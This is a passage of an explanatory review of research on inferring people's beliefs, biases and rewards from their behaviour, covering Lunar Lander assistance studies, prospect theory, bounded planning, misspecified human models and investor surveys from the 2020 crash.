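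This also makes a wrong estimate dangerous. Suppose she knows about the extra metre and correctly chooses setting 2 for a target three metres away. A robot that thinks she ignores the roll will change the setting to 1 and stop the cart a metre short.

### Simulated users with known mistakes

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose internal models they could compare with the estimates. In one test, the users moved around a grid of 49 squares with four buttons whose effects they had confused, so a user who pressed the button for "left" might go down instead. The algorithm learned from 1,000 attempts at each task, and its estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks rose from 1 towards 49. The action-intent prior helped when a user had confused the buttons in the same way everywhere. When the confusion differed from square to square, the internal model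 was much harder to learn and the prior had mixed effects.

Another simulated user, steering a point towards a target, thought the arrow keys set the point's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. Because the user ignored inertia, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The algorithm recovered the user's beliefs that the keys set velocity and that the point had no inertia. With internal-to-real transfer, the user tended to move the point straight to the target.

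A robot can also use the fitted model to learn what a misguided person wants. If the woman's cart stops at four metres, an observer who assumes that she understands it will conclude that she wanted it there, while one who knows that she ignores the roll will conclude that she was aiming for three. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the grid. They fitted a user's internal model on tasks with known rewards, then used it for inverse reinforcement learning on a task whose reward they withheld. The algorithm recovered accurate rewards this way, but not when they assumed that the user knew the real dynamics. Estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect, since beliefs and wants are hard to separate.

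Like the simulated foragers, these users chose their actions the way the equations assume, so the tests can't show how often human errors come from a mistaken internal model.

### The lunar lander study

To test the method on people, Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 participants with an average age of 24 to play Lunar Lander. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known goals. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each participant played 45 rounds unassisted and 45 assisted by internal-to-real transfer.

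The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions so that improvement with practice would not favour either. Some participants therefore received assistance before playing any unassisted rounds, so the researchers based each participant's assistance on the unassisted play of all earlier participants. Afterwards they fitted a model to the participant's own unassisted rounds and checked that it matched the one used for the assistance.

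The researchers had no formula for the game's physics, only a program with seven adjustable parameters, such as engine power and game speed. They drew 100 random combinations of these parameters and estimated how likely players were to have each one in mind. Game speed made far more difference than the other six. With those six at their usual values, the speed that best explained people's play was slower than the real one. Lowering the speed in this program weakens forces as well as slowing motion, which matches the researchers' observation that people played as though they underestimated gravity.

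With assistance, participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often. The appendix reports F-statistics of 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes (p < 0.0001 for both); chance alone would typically produce a value of about 1. Participants also rated their agreement with statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
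|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Players felt that the assisted game did what they meant much more often, even though the software was replacing some of their commands. The assisted game still seems to have been hard, since on average players were neutral about whether they had landed between the flags and leaned towards saying they had crashed.

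### Mistaken physics or too little time

Nobody can compare the fitted model with what the players believed, so Reddy and colleagues treat the success of the assistance as a reason to trust the model. But people may play as if the game were slow without believing that it is. A player who knows how fast the craft is falling but reacts late will fire the engine at the same time as someone who expects a slower fall. Unassisted players switched between actions 18 times a minute.

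Players may also have deliberately simplified the game. Someone who can't keep track of tilt, speed and thrust at once may plan as if the craft were simpler and slower than she knows it to be. Reddy and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people who know the dynamics perfectly may lack the mental resources to plan with that knowledge.

The better landings are compatible with all these explanations. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help a player with slow reactions or an overloaded memory as well as one with mistaken beliefs. With assistance, players switched actions 84 times a minute, so they could evidently press the keys fast enough, but they may have needed the slower craft to decide which keys to press.

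The finding that one internal model suited every participant is also hard to interpret. People might share a misconception about falling objects, but the common fit could also reflect their broadly similar reaction times. And with only 100 candidate models, players with somewhat different beliefs could have been matched to the same one.

The equations do not include a delay between seeing and acting. If delay was the cause, the algorithm could account for it only by attributing a false belief to the player, most naturally that the game runs slower than it does. In 2013, Matthew Golub, Steven Chase and Byron Yu published a method that did include such a delay. It was designed for brain–machine interfaces, which turn brain activity into movements of a cursor or artificial limb. Reddy and colleagues say their own method differs in part because it does not assume this delay.

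As a control, researchers could slow the whole game down without inferring players' beliefs. If players did just as well, the improvement would probably come from the extra time. Researchers could also pause the game and ask players where the craft would be in two seconds if they fired the left thruster. Wrong answers would suggest a mistaken internal model, because players would be under no time pressure. If players answered correctly but kept crashing, slow reactions or limited planning would be more likely explanations.

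Reddy and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when making judgements about projectiles. This error is different from expecting a game to run slowly, but it shows that people's internal models of motion can be systematically wrong.

The explanation for a player's errors affects what a robot should expect from that player in other situations. A player with mistaken beliefs would probably make the same errors when planning a landing on paper, and might benefit from a lesson in the game's physics, whereas a player with slow reactions would plan well on paper and gain little from the lesson.

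### Methods that assume less, or assume something different

Golub, Chase and Yu's method requires that the machine respond in proportion to the person's commands, apart from random noise, and that the person's losses grow with the square of her error. Reddy and colleagues dropped both restrictions. Anna Rafferty and colleagues had earlier inferred students' misconceptions from their actions in educational games and used them to write personalised hints, but their method was limited to a fixed list of possible misconceptions. Inverse soft Q-learning can adjust an internal model continuously, although in the lander study it was also limited to a list of possible models.

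The method can't yet handle very detailed beliefs. In their continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues used internal models with at most seven parameters, and they say that larger models would require better ways of choosing among those that fit equally well. A model of someone's beliefs about how a jointed robot arm moves could easily need more than seven parameters.

The need for known tasks is another restriction. In 2016 Michael Herman and colleagues published a method that estimates rewards and dynamics together. The method includes the person's beliefs about the dynamics, but in their experiments they constrained these to match the real dynamics, because they wanted to learn rewards from less data. Wu and colleagues let their simulated forager have mistaken beliefs about the rules, and estimated these beliefs along with its costs.

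*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also estimates a person's rewards and internal model together. The observer chooses a number, λ, to express how accurate he thinks her model is. A very high λ amounts to assuming that her beliefs are correct, while a low one assumes little about them. He has to justify his choice of λ with something other than her behaviour.

*Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025), which draws on Golub's research, jointly estimates the properties of a system and of whoever is controlling it, when the observer sees only part of what happens.

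*Supervised Reward Inference* instead learns from examples how people's behaviour relates to their rewards, so designers needn't specify whether errors come from mistaken physics, short-sightedness or anything else. The rewards in the examples must be known, and the people must make the same kinds of error as the person the robot will meet. To support learning this relationship, the paper cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that assuming the wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to the wrong rewards. The proof also applies to the lander method, because Reddy and colleagues learn the player's internal model from data but assume the rest of her decision process. Her slow reactions, for example, could distort any rewards that a robot inferred from her play.

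### When beliefs change with practice

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal model stays fixed while they observe her. They consider this reasonable for someone who has had some practice and still finds the controls unintuitive. But if the woman learns that her cart rolls on and starts allowing for it, a robot still using its old estimate will wrongly alter her commands.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tried to infer how people revise their internal models. They used recordings of people learning to control a robot to train a neural network. After each movement, the network estimates the person's new internal model from what she has seen and done so far. The recordings don't show what people believed, so the researchers trained the network to produce the beliefs that made their actions most probable.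 This method doesn't assume that people learn by Bayes' rule.

But a person with changing beliefs has a new policy at every moment, and working out each one would take far too long. Tian and colleagues therefore returned to simple dynamics and squared losses like those in Golub's work, for which a formula gives the policy directly. They tested the network on simulated learners, some of whom adjusted their beliefs after every observation and others only after a large surprise. As the network got better at predicting these learners' actions, its estimates of their beliefs also became more accurate.

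They then studied people who used hand gestures to guide a robot arm around four points on a table. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift to one side. Twelve people provided recordings of unassisted learning, and ten others used the arm with and without the robot trying to teach them about the drift. When teaching, the robot blended its own commands with theirs and exaggerated the drift at first to make it easier to notice. People's own commands were closer to optimal when the robot was teaching them (p = 0.001).

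This was a small study of people with technical backgrounds, who made three attempts of about a minute in each condition. Tian and colleagues could not observe anyone's internal model, so they judged it by the quality of people's commands. Someone may give better commands because she has learned to push against the drift, without an accurate idea of how the arm moves.

Unlike the teaching robot, internal-to-real transfer gives a person little reason to change her beliefs, because it makes the machine behave as she expects. The lander players may have rated their understanding of the physics higher partly because assistance had brought the game closer to the physics they seemed to expect.

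### How much an agent's choices can reveal about its model

An observer can learn only part of what someone believes from a few landing sites or targets. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied artificial agents that will pursue any of a large set of goals. They proved that if such an agent is good enough at goals with many steps, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment. An observer can extract this model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

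The observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible ways of succeeding. Suppose a robot will try a stiff door ten times, and each attempt has a 0.7 chance of opening it. The observer lets the robot choose between "the door opens more than six times" and "the door opens at most six times". A competent robot will choose "more than six", which has a probability of 0.65. If the observer raises the number to seven, the robot will choose "at most seven", which has a probability of 0.62. The observer can infer from this switch that the chance of opening the door is about 0.7.

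Longer goals give more precise estimates. If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the greatest number of steps in the goals and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. For a result with a probability of one half, an agent that falls short by no more than 10 per cent on goals of up to 101 steps would reveal the probability to within 0.075. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

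They also proved that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent's choices show which action it thinks is more likely to produce a result, but not how likely. The woman's single moves with the cart were informative only because the observer was choosing from a short list of internal models.

The main theorem concerns the real dynamics, since an agent that succeeds at so many goals must have learned roughly how its environment works. To recover a mistaken model, Richens and colleagues change one assumption, requiring the agent to do well according to its own model, whether or not it succeeds in reality. The same procedure then returns that model. The new assumption resembles Reddy and colleagues' assumption that people act nearly optimally given what they believe.

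Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees its whole environment and never chooses at random, neither of which is true of people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions and needs only much simpler goals, each with two sub-goals. It still defines the goals by the real state of the environment, even when the agent can't see it. An observer could give software a long series of such goals, but a person learning to use a robot arm will attempt only a handful, so the observer would still need a prior, or a short list of likely misconceptions, to work out what she believes about the arm.

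## When an action comes from noise, bias or limited planning instead

An observer who looks only for mistaken beliefs will attribute one to anyone who acts badly, even someone who knows the facts. The investor who sold in a falling market may share the observer's forecast of a recovery. Perhaps she can't bear to watch her savings shrink, or always sells when prices drop. Either would lead to the same sale as a pessimistic forecast, but she would behave differently from a pessimist in other circumstances, and the observer can use those differences to test each explanation.

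### Random error and distorted risks

Random error is the easiest alternative to test. Under noisy rationality, mistakes become rarer as the loss from them grows. The optimist in the stock example sells 27 per cent of the time when holding is better for her by one point, but would sell only 5 per cent of the time if it were better by three. She never picks the worse of two options more than half the time, however low β is. So noise can't explain why someone regularly chooses the worse option, provided the observer is right about which option is worse.

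In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them return the car late, which carried a different fine. In one version, the light turned red for only 5 per cent of drivers who accelerated, so accelerating was better on average. Most participants stopped anyway. When one option was better by a wide margin, participants took it in 93 per cent of trials, so they were not choosing carelessly.

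Kwon and colleagues accounted for these choices with cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward R with a perceived value,

v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses.

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make each additional dollar count for less. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion). The model also distorts probabilities, typically making rare events seem more likely than they are and common ones less likely. The person then chooses noisily based on these altered values and probabilities.

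Suppose the investor thinks she is equally likely to gain 8 points or lose 6 by holding her shares. Her expected return is 1 per cent, the same as the optimist's. If she counts losses double (λ = 2, with a and b equal to 1), holding is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 12 = −2 to her, and her chance of selling rises from 0.27 to 0.88.

The observer could distinguish the loss-averse investor from a pessimist by offering a bet that wins 8 points if prices fall and loses 6 if they rise. A pessimist who considered the same two outcomes would have to put the chance of a fall at 13 in 14 to expect a loss of 5 points from holding. She would value the bet at 7 points and almost certainly take it. The loss-averse investor would value it at −2 and refuse it 88 per cent of the time.

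A robot that mistakes risk aversion for noise can get in people's way. Kwon and colleagues had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. Using a noisily rational model, the robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower. They built the stable one in 75 per cent of trials, so the arm often reached for the cup they wanted. The ten participants finished faster when the robot used a risk-aware model. They could have preferred the stable tower without misjudging how often the unstable one would collapse. If the perceived value of a reward is its square root, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 0.2 × 10.2, or about 2.

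### Temptation and habit

Hyperbolic discounting, which Evans and colleagues weighed against false beliefs in explaining Beth's detour, can make a person abandon a plan without learning anything new. Someone who discounts this way may also pay to remove her own options, for example by hiring a trainer to get her out of bed at six. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would have no reason to pay, because she could follow her plan without the trainer.

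Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* explains such reversals by the interaction of a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. In its example, the fast system's reward is 1 for a donut and 0 for a kale smoothie, and the slow system's reward is −1 for the donut and 1 for the smoothie. The person maximises the slow system's reward minus a control cost, which is ψ times the reward the fast system loses by not getting its preferred option. If she is choosing a snack to eat now, the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so she picks the smoothie only if ψ is below 2.

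If she chooses a snack for tomorrow, both systems discount it, but the fast one discounts it more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for the fast system and 0.99 for the slow one, she picks kale whenever ψ is below 2 × 0.99 / 0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would therefore eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich simulated people with these two systems walking around a grid that contained a donut and a kale smoothie. Those who started near the donut ate it, while others took a detour around it to reach the kale. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked donuts, even with 50 paths from every starting square and the correct discount factors. A robot that relied on this result would bring donuts to people who had gone out of their way to avoid them. Inference with the right two-system model recovered both systems' preferences. But treating the slow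 system's reward as what the person really wants is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Reversals alone do not show whether someone has two systems or discounts hyperbolically, since both explanations predict them. People's quick and considered judgements also seem to differ about risk and about helping others, which is one reason to consider two systems. The fast system may also work by habit, repeating whatever was rewarded before without predicting the consequences. Someone acting from habit would keep doing the same thing for a while after learning that it was no longer rewarded.

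### Limited search and slips

A person may also know all the relevant facts but fail to work out what follows from them. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate this with a maze containing two stars. An agent goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding the route to the orange star takes more search, even though that route is no longer than the easy one. A noisily rational model cannot explain the difference, because in that model the probability of an action depends on its value, not on how hard the value is to work out.

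Jacob and colleagues instead infer someone's goals together with their search budget, such as the number of moves they look ahead. The planning methods used improve an answer step by step, so running the longest search also gives the answer for every smaller budget. In mazes, the model predicted 44 per cent of simulated agents' moves in situations not used for fitting, compared with 20 per cent for a noisily rational model. The test favoured the search-budget model because the agents were built to search in just the way it assumes.

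The gain was much smaller in human chess, where the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for a rival search model and 42.1 per cent for a model with no search. The inferred budgets are stronger evidence that the method measures something real, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied how observers understand several kinds of mistake. Their simulated agents can temporarily confuse a goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out an action they did not intend. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys has probably made a slip in action. If she turns back only when she reaches the bus stop, she more likely failed to plan.

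In the first experiment, 18 people watched agents collect gems from behind locked doors. One agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, although it needed to collect two more keys first, and got stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, people recognised that the agent wanted the red gem. A noisily rational model assigned a higher probability than before to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. In the second experiment, 27 people watched agents spell words with blocks. When an agent stacked "paer", people inferred that it meant "pear", while the noisily rational model rated "reap" as more likely because it took fewer moves to spell from there.

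The full model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 and 0.86 in the two experiments. Simpler models did as well or slightly better on some kinds of mistake. For example, when agents collecting gems made only slips in action, models that allowed only for such slips fitted best. Alanqary and colleagues gave the agents and observers the same accurate model of the environment, so the candidate explanations never included a false belief. Yet a false belief, such as thinking that the second door was open, could explain the wasted key equally well.

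The investor's sale could have any of these causes, and the observer would need different evidence for each.

| Explanation of the sale | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Gloomy forecast | She bets on further falls, and stops selling when good evidence changes her forecast |
| Random error | She sells less often as the cost of a wrong sale rises |
| Loss aversion | She avoids shares but also refuses a favourable bet on further falls |
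| Distorted probabilities | She correctly states a small risk of a crash but acts as if it were larger |
| Hyperbolic discounting, or a fast and a slow system | She tells her broker to hold next month, then cancels the instruction when next month comes |
| Habit | She sells whenever prices drop, even after saying that she expects a recovery |
| Limited search | She holds when given more time to think, without any new facts about the market |
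| Slip | She buys the shares back as soon as she notices the sale |

### Can a belief justify any action?

An observer who may add beliefs freely could explain away every result in the table. If the investor refuses to bet on further falls, perhaps she is a pessimist who thinks the bookmaker won't pay. If she buys her shares back, perhaps her forecast changed within the minute. The objection is sound against such an observer, because an explanation that fits any evidence can't be used to predict what the investor will do next.

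The same problem applies to biases. Kwon and colleagues found that their risk-aware model could fit both simulated drivers who sped through a light that turned red 95 per cent of the time and real drivers who stopped at a light that rarely turned red. An observer who can choose someone's attitude to risk after seeing what she did can explain nearly any gamble. Explanations based on beliefs or biases are testable only if the observer limits them before seeing the evidence.

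A prior over beliefs, based on what the person has seen and what people in her position usually think, limits which beliefs the observer can plausibly use to explain her action. Suppose he knows from other clients that 1 in 100 pessimists distrusts the bookmaker. He would then expect a pessimist to refuse the bet less than 1 per cent of the time, and the loss-averse investor to refuse it 88 per cent of the time. A refusal is therefore strong evidence against pessimism, unless he raises his estimate of distrust just to keep pessimism as the explanation.

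Bayes' rule also penalises flexible hypotheses, as it did with the temptation explanation of Beth's detour. Suppose the investor sells on ten days running and has no need for cash (c = 0). One hypothesis is that she has a single lasting forecast, either gloomy (m = −5) or equally hopeful (m = 5). Another is that she forms a new forecast each day. In the best version of each hypothesis, her forecast is gloomy on all ten days, and the probability of all ten sales is 0.935.

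But the observer must average over all the forecasts each hypothesis allows. If gloomy and hopeful forecasts are equally likely beforehand, the lasting forecast gives the ten sales a probability of 0.47, while the daily forecasts give them 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. The daily forecasts could have explained any other sequence of trades equally well, so explaining this one is little evidence for them. If she had sold on five days and held on five, the daily forecasts would have been a far better explanation.

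An observer who has fitted a model to some of a person's choices can also test it on others, as Jacob and colleagues did with their mazes and with chess. In their online survey about the cup towers, Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. This favours the risk-aware model because it has more adjustable numbers, and they warn that it could overfit when data are scarce. The noisily rational model's failure is still informative, because no value of β would let it predict that most people would choose the worse tower.

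The observer can also see how someone responds to new information. Kwon and colleagues told drivers in some trials that the chance of a red light was 5 per cent, and most still stopped. If they had stopped only because they overestimated this chance, telling them the figure should have changed their decision. Their stopping is better evidence of risk aversion, or of distorted probabilities, than of a simple false belief. But the drivers may not have believed the figure, or may have cared about a crash as well as the fines.

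This problem of trust also weakens the test for the investor. If figures on past recoveries always persuaded a pessimist, her chance of selling after seeing them would fall to 0.27. A loss-averse investor who already expected 1 per cent would still have a 0.88 chance of selling, so another sale would favour loss aversion by about 3.3 to 1. If the figures persuaded half of all pessimists, a pessimist's chance of selling would be 0.63, and the same sale would favour loss aversion by only 1.4 to 1.

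### What a wrong model of the person costs

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a robot loses by using the wrong explanation for a person's actions. They had to simulate people because there is no record of real people's true rewards to check the estimates against. They changed one part of the Bellman update at a time to produce different kinds of irrationality. For example, short-sighted people had a lower discount factor or planned only a few steps ahead.

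Two of these changes amount to mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. People with an illusion of control acted as if likely outcomes were more certain than they were. The researchers modelled this by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling. With n = 2, an action that works 80 per cent of the time seems to work 94 per cent.

When the robot treated these people as noisily rational, its estimates of their rewards could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In an invented example of this, a woman repeatedly walks to a nearby café worth 2 to her. A restaurant further away is worth 4, but she never considers it because she plans only four steps ahead. The robot knows what the café is worth to her and thinks the restaurant is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4.

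A robot that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, and ignores the cost of walking, expects her to choose the café 73 per cent of the time if the restaurant is worth 1, but only 12 per cent of the time if it is worth 4. After she visits the café three times, the robot lowers its probability for the true value, 4, from 0.5 to 0.004. If the robot instead assumed that she planned three steps ahead, it would have the wrong number of steps but would still correctly treat the restaurant as too far ahead for her to consider. Its probability would correctly stay at 0.5, because her visits to the café give no evidence about the restaurant's value.

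Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong parameter did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A robot that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, having a low discount factor and planning only a limited number of steps ahead, also did better.

They also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's rewards than rational behaviour, if the robot models it correctly. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so the robot learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave the robot about half the information it needed to identify a driver's reward.

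A year later, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person has to be to infer their rewards. One discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a wheel. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the reward estimate would be more than half the largest possible.

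To prove this, they imagine someone who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under certain rewards she very strongly prefers actions almost identical to the recorded ones. The range of preferred actions is so narrow that it barely affects her overall behaviour, but the range includes every recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

Their other main theorem rules her out by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly as rewards change. Roughly, increasing the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. (The formal condition is strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails.) Under this assumption,

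average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for someone with her rewards, averaged over the situations she visits. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on rewards. As the model's predictions approach her real behaviour, the limit on the reward error shrinks in proportion.

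They tested this on simulated people who misunderstood the dynamics or were short-sighted, and found that reward errors tended to be small when D was small. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained software to imitate them. They treated this imitation as the true human policy and mixed it in increasing proportions into a model of near-perfect play. The reward error fell as the proportion rose. This was an easy test, because each improved model contained more of the policy they had treated as true. A real attempt to improve a model might fix one error and introduce another.

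The two papers seem to disagree about how much a wrong model matters mostly because they describe errors of different sizes. The noisily rational model of the woman at the café is very inaccurate. It gives a 12 per cent chance to something she always does, so D is 2.1 for each choice. The model with the wrong number of steps predicts her behaviour exactly, so D is zero. How much a wrong model matters depends on how far its predictions are from what people do, and a model of the right type can be close even if its parameters are wrong.

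Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model would recover the person's rewards from the data. This is false for the woman at the café, because even a correct model could not reveal what the restaurant is worth to her. They also measure the distance between a single best estimate and the truth, whereas Chan and colleagues measure the probability a robot gives to the truth, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Hong and colleagues' reassuring limit on D can also be too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, two actions and rewards of at most 1, their formula for mistaken dynamics only guarantees that D is below 40,000 times the error in the person's internal model.

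### People who are still learning, or who fall short

A person may also choose badly because she is still learning what her options are worth. The 2026 paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models such people and analyses two assumptions about how they improve. Under the weaker assumption, known as no regret, her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then treat her latest choice as the best one, and his guesses will do almost as well as her choices.

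But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also proves that an observer can't be sure of learning more than this. If an investor tries three funds and settles on the first, her choices need not reveal whether she thinks the second is terrible or nearly as good.

The stronger assumption is that she chooses noisily and that her estimates of her options' values approach the true values quickly enough. Her early mistakes then matter less over time, and an observer who knows β can work out the values from how often she picks each option. If β is 1 and she eventually chooses one fund 73 per cent of the time and another 27 per cent, the first is worth one point more to her. Both assumptions require her choices to become good eventually, so they do not hold for a lander player who keeps crashing because she never learns how strong gravity is.

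*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about why people fall short of the best possible behaviour. For each person, the observer states an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short under the true reward. He then keeps every reward function that is consistent with all these limits. Suppose one commuter always takes route A, another always takes route B, and each is at most 0.1 short of the best. The observer then rules out any reward function that rates A or B more than 0.1 below the best route. Each additional commuter either rules out more reward functions or leaves the set unchanged.

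Kim and colleagues prove that this method can come close to the set of rewards that would make the best policy optimal, even if nobody observed is near the best, provided the people observed behave in enough different ways. But the stated limits must be correct. If the first commuter were really 0.2 short, the observer would rule out the true reward, so he needs to know roughly how far people fall short before he can work out what they want. Limits that are too generous leave many candidates, and these always include a reward function that rates every route equally unless the observer adds further restrictions.

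An observer could use this method on the pessimistic investor without knowing that she is a pessimist, provided he could say how much her sales might cost her. He might learn that she wants to keep her savings. But the method does not estimate her forecast, so he could not use it to predict whether figures on past recoveries would stop her from selling.

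## What investors believe when they sell in a falling market

Unlike the investor in the stock example, who never tells the observer what she expects, thousands of real investors have told economists their forecasts. The economists could also see what these investors did with their money. The data confirm that people with gloomier forecasts hold fewer shares and are more likely to sell when they trade, but the link between forecasts and actions is much weaker than in the stock example.

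### Forecasts matched to accounts

*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) links surveys of clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company, to records of each person's holdings and trades. The surveys were sent every two months, and the revised version of the paper covers 46,419 responses from February 2017 to June 2020. The average respondent was 60 years old and had $520,000 at Vanguard, about two-thirds of it in shares.

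The survey's respondents estimated the return on the US stock market over the next year and the next ten years. They also estimated the likelihood of various returns, including a loss of more than 30 per cent, and rated their confidence in their answers. On average, they expected a return of 4.6 per cent over the next year, but a tenth of the answers were −1 per cent or lower and a tenth were 10 per cent or higher. About half of the variation came from lasting differences between people, and only 5 per cent from everyone's forecasts rising or falling together.

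Optimists did hold more shares. For each extra percentage point of expected return, people kept about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in shares. Giglio and colleagues compared this with a standard model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, in which the fraction of wealth to keep in shares is

(expected return − return on cash) / (A × variance of returns).

Here A measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Share returns have historically had a standard deviation of about 20 per cent a year, so their variance is 0.04. If A is 4, an extra percentage point of expected return should raise the fraction in shares by 1 / (4 × 0.04) = 6.25 points, about nine times the measured effect. A stronger dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because A would have to be 36 to match the measured effect, and even an investor with an A of 30 would keep only about 5 per cent of her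 portfolio in shares.

Some of the gap comes from careless or imprecise answers. The survey effectively asked for next year's return twice, once directly and once through the probabilities, so the researchers could use each answer to correct for errors in the other. This correction raised the effect from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Taxes matter too, because selling shares at a profit can lead to a tax bill. People who had both ordinary and tax-advantaged accounts followed their forecasts more closely in the tax-advantaged ones.

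The effect was also larger among people who often traded or checked their accounts, or who felt sure of their forecasts. For people with tax-advantaged accounts for whom all three were true, it was 3.6 points. That estimate is imprecise (standard error 1.3), but it suggests Merton's model describes some investors fairly well. Most people don't act on a forecast as promptly as the model assumes.

The trading records also show this delay. A change in an investor's forecast between two surveys barely predicted whether she would trade in the meantime. If she did trade, she was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to buy for each extra percentage point of return she had expected at the start. Knowing her forecast would therefore give an observer some idea of whether she would buy or sell when she next traded, but not of when she would trade.

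These investors may not be typical. Only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the clients Vanguard contacted for the first time completed the survey, and those who did were richer and traded more than those who didn't. *Investor expectations* adds that Vanguard's emphasis on buying and holding may attract clients whose beliefs differ from other investors'. Still, 78 per cent of respondents made at least one trade in 2017, so most were not ignoring their accounts.

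### Who sold in the crash of 2020

In February and March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the US stock market lost a third of its value in less than five weeks. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash*, ran a regular survey of investors on 11 February, close to the market's peak, an extra one on 11 March, when prices were about 20 per cent lower, and another regular one in mid-April, after a partial recovery.

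Investors' average forecast return for the next year fell from 6.4 per cent in February to 1.3 per cent in March, which was still a small gain. The average probability they gave to a loss of more than 30 per cent rose from 4.5 to 8 per cent. But their forecasts for the next ten years rose slightly, from 6.9 to 7.2 per cent a year. Calling these investors "pessimists" would therefore be misleading without saying how far ahead they were looking.

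Part of the fall in the one-year forecast may reflect uncertainty. Vanderbilt University (2025) describes research by Eric VanEpps and colleagues, who found that people who lack confidence give stock market forecasts closer to zero. Someone who answers 1 per cent may have no idea. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the 10th percentile of forecasts fell from 2 per cent in February to −10 per cent in March, and a pull towards zero would not have produced so many large negative forecasts.

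The researchers divided February's respondents into three equal groups by their forecasts at that time, then followed their trades until the end of March.

| February group | Average one-year forecast | Portfolio in shares before the crash | Change due to trading | Did not change their portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 12.2% | 73% | −1.05 points | 67% |
| Neutrals | 7.0% | 66% | −0.98 points | 73% |
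| Pessimists | 2.1% | 62% | −0.63 points | 70% |

The investors who had been most optimistic sold the most. This fits the belief explanation, because their forecasts also fell the most. Many of the gloomiest investors had been expecting a crash and became more hopeful after it happened. A robot that inferred from an optimist's sale that she was gloomy by temperament would have been wrong. Some of the optimists bought shares back before the end of March.

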